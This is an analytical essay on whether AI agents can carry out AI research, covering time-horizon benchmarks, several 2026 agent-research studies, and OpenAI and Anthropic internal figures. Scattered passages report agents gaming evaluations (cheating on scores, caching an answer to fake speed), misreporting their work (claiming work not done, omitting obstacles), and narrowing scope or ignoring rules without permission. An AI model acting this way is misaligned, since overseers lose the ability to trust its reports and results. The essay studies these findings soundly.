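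But the bonuses gave contractors a reason to work quickly. According to Witkin, each contractor who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time, and the fastest received an additional bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. If the rate is $50 and the average is four hours, a contractor who takes six hours earns $300 in wages and a $100 bonus. The fastest contractor, finishing in two hours, earns $100 in wages and $300 in bonuses. Both receive $400, but the faster one has four more hours for other paid work. A contractor who saw no chance of being the fastest would still have had a reason to work slowly.

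Whatever the net effect on the human times, it matters less for the trend, because ErnestScribbler's re-analysis showed that most errors in those times barely change the doubling time. Witkin's claim that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers is therefore too strong for the trend in software. It is closer to the truth for research, because even perfectly timed software tasks would not measure how well an agent chooses a research question.

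### Which parts of research the proxy covers

Software tasks represent some parts of a research project much better than others:

| Part of the project | How well software tasks stand in for it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code for experiments | Well | METR's suite contains many tasks of this kind |
| Improving a result that a program can measure | Well, if the measure is the right one | RE-Bench and the NanoGPT Speedrun are research problems with automatic scores |
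| Producing work that others can build on | Partly | Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests on 38% of tasks but produced nothing fit to merge |
| Designing an experiment or evaluation | Poorly | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful |
| Judging an argument | Poorly | Models with long software horizons fell short of people |
| Choosing the question | Not at all | METR's software tasks come with the question already chosen |

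The first two rows may account for most of the hours in an AI research project, so progress on software should also show up in research. There are signs that it has. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. But an employee who hands an agent a few hours of work has usually already chosen the research question.

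A simple model shows how the proxy could work for years and then stop working. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent gets both the engineering and the judgement right, and the two are independent. The chance of success is then the product of the two probabilities, so an agent with a 50% chance at each succeeds 25% of the time.

| Success at engineering | Success at judgement | Success at the project |
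|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 50% | 49.5% |

While agents are poor engineers, their success at research rises in step with their success at software, so software tasks are an excellent guide to research ability. Once they are good engineers, even a large increase in the software horizon adds very little to research success, and further progress depends on judgement. The figures are invented, and in practice better engineering would also give an agent more evidence for its judgements. But research success would still level off if judgement did not improve, and results on software tasks would not show this.

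METR's design ratings show that judgement has improved, so the 50% in the table could rise. Until someone measures how fast judgement is improving, a 40-hour software horizon is good evidence only that an agent can take over much of the engineering in a week-long project. If engineering takes four days of that week, the researcher saves most of her time but still has to supply the judgement herself.

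## What happens when agents are given research projects

The most direct way to test an agent's research ability is to give it a research project and judge what it produces. In 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in other AI models. Agents running on the same model also spent six days on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers behind those questions rejected both resulting papers. The two projects differed greatly in how much the agents had to work out for themselves.

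### Choices in designing a test

Such a test can ask the agent to reproduce a known result or to answer an open question. Reproducing a known result is easier to grade, because the grader can compare the agent's numbers with the published ones. But the agent may have seen the answer in training or may find it online, and somebody else has already established that the question was worth asking. Open questions avoid both problems, but a failure is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether anyone could have found the answer in the time available.

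Limits on time and spending also affect the result. Agents work faster than people, so a short time limit favours them and doesn't show whether they would keep improving with more time. A spending limit can stop an agent just before it succeeds, but raising the limit makes no difference if the agent stops before reaching it.

Automatic scoring only suits projects whose success can be measured with a number, and an agent may raise the number without solving the problem. Experts can judge open-ended work, but they can review only a few projects, and they may prefer the approach they would have taken themselves.

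Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that peer review is too noisy to be a good test of AI research, even though human researchers have to pass it too. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. AI systems can also produce papers easily, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. One system, The AI Scientist-v2, got one of three papers past the acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop, a result that would have seemed more impressive if the other two had not been reported.

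### RE-Bench and PaperBench

RE-Bench (2024) compared agents with human experts on engineering problems under the same time limits. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time and scored higher when both had 32 hours in total across several attempts. METR later included these problems in its time-horizon suite.

That result is for agents from 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 does unusually well on the problems METR still uses, but METR bases its pass mark on people who worked for about eight hours, so passing doesn't show that an agent would now beat experts given 32 hours.

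*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, each of which takes a human expert at least several days. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to break the papers down into 8,316 specific requirements, and a language model checked whether the agents' work met them.

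The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met an average of 21% of the requirements, weighted by importance, which does not mean that it reproduced a fifth of the papers. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Partial credit can make an agent look closer to a finished replication than it is, because some of the points are for code that looks correct. In a version of the test that graded only the code and never ran it, o1 scored 43.4%.

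These scores, too, come from models about two years old. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents can now reproduce published research far better than they could then, and Nijkamp's ten-day run is one example. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests reproduction in other scientific disciplines. Reproduction remains a limited test of research, however good agents become at it, because the published paper already contains the question, the method and the expected result.

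### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test the parts of research that reproduction leaves out. They took one question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it has seen before.

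Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, credits for renting graphics processors, and full web access. The papers' authors then graded the results on a conference scale from 1 to 6. The personas paper got a 2 (rejection) and the tables paper got a 1 (strong rejection).

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

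The agents went wrong when they tested those hypotheses. They used small datasets, mostly synthetic or hand-picked, and abandoned an idea once it failed on them. If a small experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops every idea after one failed experiment will discard 70% of the ideas that work. The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, so they discarded those early and were left with their weakest.

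The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

A separate AI session reviewed the agents' finished drafts over fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but mixed them in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

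Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness to check whether the earlier harness had caused the problems. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

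Two projects are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, a bias they disclose. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative findings. These limitations do not explain away the result, because the AI reviewers also rejected the drafts and the published reviews cite specific errors.

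People helped with the runs by fixing a fault in the harness, extending the deadline by a day after seeing drafts that the agents themselves rated below acceptance, and asking for a more readable rewrite. Because of this help, the project would have failed the strict reading of Amodei's test even if the graders had accepted the papers.

### Open problems with stated conditions

The agents may have failed because nobody had told them exactly what a good answer would look like. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One of the 15 projects is to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. For each project, agents received the original paper,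 its code and data, and the full list of conditions, and they had no time limit.

Nine agents each wrote one paper for each of 15 projects, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. Of these, 114 failed the integrity checks, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done, reported numbers that contradicted its own records, or described a method that did not match its code. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity checks on 11 projects, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents did not pass them on any project.

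A score of zero doesn't show how close the agents came, because a paper had to pass every item. If a project had 30 independent items and an agent passed each one 95% of the time, it would pass all of them on only 21% of attempts. The grader was also an AI, GPT-6 Astra, the same model that did best on integrity.

The integrity result is harder to reconcile with Kirgis and colleagues' study, which found no evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented its experiments in the final papers. In Lee and colleagues' study, the same model failed the integrity checks on all 15 projects. The two studies used different standards, since a mismatch between a paper and its code can fail an integrity check even when it is an honest mistake. The main agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had instructions to double-check the sessions it delegated work to, and it caught five false reports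 that way.

Stating the conditions in advance was therefore not enough. The agents still had to judge whether they had met them, and Lee and colleagues found that the agents judged their own work leniently. The agents also reduced the scope of their projects without permission and, like Kirgis's agents, did not backtrack often enough when an approach failed.

### Projects with a score

An agent doesn't have to rely on its own judgement if a program scores its work as it goes. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks of this kind, such as making a program run faster or improving a machine-learning model. Each task began with a working version that performed poorly, and the agent had two to 12 hours to improve it. A program scored the result on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the starting version and an expert's solution.

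Every model attempted each task three times, for 756 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739. The weakest model's average was 0.237 lower, but the gap shrank to 0.122 when only each model's best attempt at each task counted. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but not consistently. A user who has a program to score the work can keep the best attempt.

The agents were better at carrying out ideas than at choosing them. The models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on a 0-to-1 measure of how reliably their changes produced working results, but only 0.47 to 0.61 on a measure of how quickly their chosen directions led to a strong solution. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the models also differed more on the second.

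New methods were rare. Li and colleagues examined the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in all, and counted three as novel. In 111 cases, the agent had combined several established techniques. In another 16, it had exploited a shortcut in the evaluation. In a separate experiment, one model stored the answer to a standard calculation during the warm-up and returned it once the timer was running, which made the calculation appear faster.

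Li and colleagues conclude that current agents are closer to engineering optimisers than to autonomous researchers. The conclusion fits their results, but the tasks could hardly have led to a different one. The score rewarded better performance regardless of method, so a sensible human engineer would also have tried established techniques first. People reviewed only the solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 had labelled as novel, so they may have missed novel solutions that the model had not labelled as such.

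Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn anything during a run. About halfway through, they gave the current solution to a fresh copy of the agent, without the original agent's history, notes or code comments, and compared the next version each produced. The agent that kept its memory did better on average for six of the seven models, by between 0.04 and 0.15 points. Memory sometimes hurt performance, because the agent held on to a wrong conclusion or kept refining a solution that had stopped improving. Kirgis's agents got stuck in much the same way during a much longer run.

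### Ten known failures in AI models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most successful of these projects. For each alignment failure studied, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small model to stop the behaviour. The failures included deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and complying with harmful requests hidden in a trick prompt. The work came largely from Anthropic, which also makes Claude Opus 4.8.

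An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, propose a method, and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared a leaderboard and a forum, and kept working for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

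share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If the original model behaves well 40% of the time and the trained model 70%, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the rest. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

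The agents raised the scores for all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the behaviour in longer test conversations in almost every comparison. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass the original benchmarks.

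Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted each idea without seeing its score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If the scores contain any noise, the highest of 150 will be partly due to luck.

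With the benchmarks, the agents avoided much of the work that Kirgis's agents had to do for themselves. The benchmarks defined the failure, so the agents did not have to decide what to study. An agent could find out within about an hour whether an idea had helped, and drop a bad one before working on it for days. The benchmarks also ranked the results, so the agents did not have to judge when their work was good enough to submit. People had also tested whether the benchmarks were suitable. When agents optimised for just one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the outcome depended on someone having chosen a varied set.

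For an open question, choosing that set is part of the research. A team that suspects a new kind of deception has no benchmark for it and must use judgement to design one, starting with what would count as an example.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that without such a check, agents could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, leaving people wrongly confident that an AI system is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind. Even with a check, 2.4% of their 1,601 methods involved cheating, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these cases, though the agents were not trying very hard to evade it.

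### Erdős problems

Mathematics offers open questions whose answers a computer can check. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which remain unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, an AI has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Software can then verify every step, so no expert has to check the proof.

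The fixed list also addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, who noted that AI companies announce their successes in mathematics but not their failures. Nobody can work out a company's success rate without knowing how many problems it tried.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. Each had one attempt per problem, which ended when the model solved the problem, spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247.

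Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more problems. One of these solutions cost $1,384, so the $300 limit had hidden some of the model's ability. But the extra spending achieved little for its size, as all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The model solved its original two problems in all ten attempts at them, and it failed all 172 attempts on most of the others. Repeated runs of METR's software tasks show a similar pattern.

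Requiring a formal proof can also hide a model's mathematical ability. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model with the right idea could easily run out of money before finishing such a translation.

The 3% score is already a poor guide to what AI can do with more resources. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions count as research, but they came from outside the benchmark's fixed budget, so they don't show how often an agent would succeed at a problem it was given.

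### Specification, length and feedback

The studies differ in how much people specified in advance, and in what the agents could find out while they worked:

| Study | Specified in advance | Feedback during the work | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | The question | AI reviews of drafts | Six days | Authors rejected both papers |
| Lee and colleagues | The direction and all conditions for success | The agent's own judgement | About 14 hours on average | No paper out of 135 met every condition |
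| Adamczewski and Bloom | The exact statement to prove or disprove | A check that accepts only a complete proof | Up to 72 hours | Best model solved 2 of 68 |
| Li and colleagues | The goal, a working start and a score | A score for each version | 2 to 12 hours | Best model averaged 0.739 out of 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | The failure, the benchmarks and the model to train | A score for each method | Up to 48 hours | Improvement on all ten failures |

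Running time doesn't explain the results. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents work for a week on two much larger models, and the agents reduced all ten failures together. Lee's agents had no deadline, but they stopped after an average of 14 hours and failed.

The time a person would need might explain more, but it is unknown for most of these projects. Kirgis's graders had spent months on their own papers, which makes those questions both time-consuming and loosely specified, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Human time has no clear meaning for an unsolved Erdős problem, because no person has solved it.

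How precisely a task is specified is a better guide to agents' success than running time, although it doesn't correctly rank the studies by success. The Erdős problems have the most precise goal, but they are also extremely hard, and the best model failed on 97% of them. Lee's agents knew every condition for success but never met all of them. The agents did best where they could reliably measure partial progress. An agent whose score rises from 20% to 30% has reason to continue in the same direction, but it can't use Lean to find out whether an unfinished proof contains the right idea.

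When people build a reliable score that agents can check often, they also do part of the work of dividing a long project into short ones. Chen's agents began each proposal in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what they had already tried. Their 48 hours consisted of many small projects, and a failed one set them back little. In measuring time horizons, METR would not count such a run as a single 48-hour task. Frequent scores help less when experiments are slow, which is why Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of work.

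The studies also set very different standards. The alignment agents succeeded if they improved a model's behaviour, and they could do so with familiar techniques. 98% of their methods for reducing excessive agreement with users built on the same earlier approach. Kirgis's agents had to write a paper worthy of a top conference. They made a few minor findings that interested the graders, for instance that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely. If one useful finding had been enough, both of their projects might have counted as successes.

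## How often agents finish research work inside AI companies

Outside researchers can give agents only a few research projects, and someone has to choose each one and write it down. An AI company can instead look at the work its own researchers hand to agents every day. OpenAI did this in a report of 18 November 2026, which estimates how often agents finished research tasks on their own:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
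|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are low for models whose benchmark horizons are many hours long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should complete well over half of four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed about a third.

### How OpenAI counts a success

In an earlier report, published on 6 September, OpenAI explained how it had measured agents' success up to July. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that sorted agents' tasks by how long they would take a person and by whether the agent succeeded. The analysis covered only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and its graphs omit any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

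The task lengths are therefore estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also inflates the agents' success rate, because agents can more easily check their work as they go when the result is clear. For example, if 60 out of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and an agent completes 46% of those but only 25% of the other 40, its success rate across all 100 is about 38%.

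OpenAI also calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so some of the "research tasks" are ordinary engineering or support work.

The September report counted a task as a success even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed by themselves. If half of October's successes had also needed help, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean a total success rate of 70%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI changed its methodology between the two reports, as Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

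Successes may be harder to count with newer models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its two November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A classifier or busy researcher relying on these reports could mistake an unfinished task for a finished one.

### Which work agents finish, and whose ideas they carry out

Success varied more between kinds of work than between the two lengths of task:

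| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the other three come from OpenAI's summary. TechRadar also reports rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

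The lowest figure, for inference and serving code, is surprising. This code runs finished models for their users, so writing it is software engineering, the field where benchmark horizons are longest. But it has to work with a large existing system, and Lee notes that workplace tasks, unlike self-contained benchmark tasks, are often connected to other tasks. Agents can evidently fail at real software work for reasons that have little to do with choosing research questions.

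The 79% for monitoring may also overstate how well agents monitor training runs. If most runs go well, an agent can often succeed by correctly reporting that nothing is wrong. The difficult cases are the runs that fail in an unfamiliar way, and an average over all runs is a poor measure of how well agents handle them.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind two recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Models had helped carry out the ideas.

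GPT-6.2 Astra was released on the day of the November report. Some of the researchers described developing ideas for it in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring, however, credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

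These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to say afterwards who contributed what to a conversation. They suggest that agents had begun to contribute to ideas in one area by November, though through discussion, not by running a project alone. Researchers also complained that agents lacked research taste and produced low-quality work that needed close review. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

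### From two success rates to a time horizon

OpenAI's success rates for two bands of task length are enough for a rough estimate of a workplace time horizon. METR's formula sets the odds of success at (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the time the task takes a human and β is the slope. With success rates at two task lengths, we can solve for h and β.

The first step is to assign each band a single length, its geometric midpoint. For two to four hours, this is √(2 × 4), or 2.83 hours (about 170 minutes). For four to eight hours, it is 5.66 hours.

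In March, the odds of success were 0.23/0.77, or 0.299, in the shorter band and 0.13/0.87, or 0.149, in the longer one. The odds halved as the length doubled, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is then 170 × 0.299, or about 51 minutes. The 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 13 minutes.

In October, the odds were 0.852 and 0.538. They fell by a factor of only 1.58 as task length doubled, so β is about 0.66. The 50% horizon is 170 minutes × 0.852^(1/0.66), or 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is 2.2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.66), or 16 minutes.

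| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, β | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 h | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Success on a 40-hour task, extrapolated | 2% | 13% | – |

The 80% horizon barely changed because agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. In October, researchers could hand over much longer work with some hope of success, but they still could not count on the agent to finish a half-hour job.

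A curve with two parameters can always fit two points perfectly, so the fit can't show whether the curve is wrong. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors in the success rates. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. At 40%, it would be two minutes. The same changes move the 50% horizon only between 1.8 and 2.4 hours.

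The 50% horizon in October is close to the task lengths OpenAI reported on, so its increase is fairly credible. The 80% horizon lies far below those lengths and depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. It barely changed, but a fit that included success rates for shorter tasks might show otherwise.

### Does OpenAI have an automated research intern?

In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set the deadline in October 2025. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

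The published evidence supports most of this definition. Agents complete well-defined research tasks, and "under human direction" allows for the interventions that OpenAI found in more than half of the longer successes. The evidence is weakest for tasks lasting a few days, because the headline success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours. Extending October's curve to 24 hours, or three eight-hour days, gives an unaided success rate of about 17%. The rate with human help would be higher, but these figures are not enough to calculate it.

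OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify a success rate. A system that "can" carry out a three-day task might finish one in six such tasks or nine in ten. So OpenAI's claim could well be true by its own definition and still be far from meeting Amodei's requirement that the agent go off and finish the work. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. eWeek describes the intern as a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers.

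### Google's figures and the gap with benchmarks

Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam puts the 80% horizon at Google at about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. That figure matches the two-band estimate above, but partly by chance, since the two-band estimate includes no such adjustment.

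Naam compares these figures with predictions based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. He uses a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five-point increase in ECI. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their workplace horizons. He concludes that the well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about current abilities and future growth.

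The gap between workplace and benchmark horizons depends heavily on the chosen success rate. At 50%, the two-band estimate for OpenAI is 2.2 hours and METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, a gap of at least sevenfold, although this compares different companies' models. The 33-fold figure is also a ratio of two extrapolations. The benchmark horizons are predictions from an index, and a small change in the data can change an 80% workplace horizon several-fold.

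Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose at 16.4 points a year, which by his rule should have lengthened the 80% horizon nearly fourfold between March and October, but on the two-band estimate that horizon grew by about 30%. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so the gap widened there too, but much more slowly.

### Why agents do worse at work than on benchmarks

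Some requests may have been impossible to fulfil as written, but Naam has allowed for these and finds that his conclusions hardly change. Impossible requests most affect horizons measured at high success rates. If one request in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 80% of the time, and its measured 80% horizon falls to almost nothing. Removing that fifth from October's figures would raise the success rates to 57.5% and 43.75%, the 50% horizon to 4.1 hours and the 80% horizon to 44 minutes.

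A vague request should not fully excuse an agent's failure, because the agent can ask for clarification. Working out what the requester wants is part of the job, and an agent that guesses wrong and spends the afternoon on the wrong problem has failed at it.

Differences in how fast people work could explain a bigger part of the gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers who knew the project. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long OpenAI's own experts would need, a task it rates at 16 minutes might take 80 minutes to almost five hours by METR's measure. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between two- and sevenfold. Naam accepts a difference of up to tenfold, which would leave a three- to fourfold gap.

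The correction is far from certain because METR's ratio comes from a handful of short jobs, and OpenAI's September report describes the classifier's estimates only as the time "a human" would take. If those estimates reflect an ordinary programmer's time, most of the gap remains.

Changes in what researchers delegate make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI observed that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level work as the year went on. Harder assignments would lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' improvement. But researchers may also have learned which tasks agents do well and started assigning them more often, which would raise the rate. Suppose half of all assignments are monitoring training, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are writing inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. The average success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to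 70% of assignments, the average rises to 63%, although the agents are no better at either task. OpenAI warns that part of the reported improvement may come from changes like this, according to Infobae.

Despite these explanations, there is still evidence that agents are weak at some of the work. Their users report faults including poor research judgement, poor experiment planning and unreliable results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that Kirgis's agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, which can't be explained by a vague request.

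The difference in human baselines seems the most likely reason for most of the gap in length, because it is the only one with a measured effect of the right size. It doesn't explain a growing gap well, since there is no obvious reason for experts' advantage over contractors to increase within seven months. A growing gap would suggest harder assignments or weaknesses that benchmark progress does not fix. OpenAI's figures can't distinguish between the two.

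### The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a different measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead". In September, it reported that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Rodriguez says people were still supervising the models, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

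The index can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. If a laboratory has 100 tasks and researchers give 50 to agents, which complete 23 without help, the agents' success rate is 46%, but they have done only 23% of the laboratory's tasks. A company could raise the share of its tasks that agents complete by delegating more, even if agents failed just as often. Because people supervise the work that Claude leads, the index also doesn't show how much of that work would have succeeded without supervision.

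### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and it published its findings on 5 November. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, internal staff surveys and documents on autonomous research contributions. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

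METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

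Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If that means 80% of the increase in speed, then without AI, progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is very uncertain about the 80% figure.

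Most of this acceleration came from AI assisting people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, though METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish writes that METR concludes AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". That finding matters more for Amodei's test than the rate of progress does, and it comes from an outside group with unusual access to his company.

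Readers have to take much of METR's report on trust because Anthropic redacted the full version, which was about 100 pages long. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. OpenAI's success rates, however, come only from OpenAI, whereas METR assessed Anthropic independently.

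Critics have focused on the published test scores. Ord points out that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After adjusting for that jump, he estimates that progress was about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic did not redact. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

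METR notes two further weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster by comparison.

Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also read a private version, thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic said in a later filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one. Anthropic based this claim partly on what it expects from its next models.

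### How research can speed up while agents still need people

An agent can save a researcher a lot of time without finishing a project. METR (2026) made this point in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, whose argument it criticised for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

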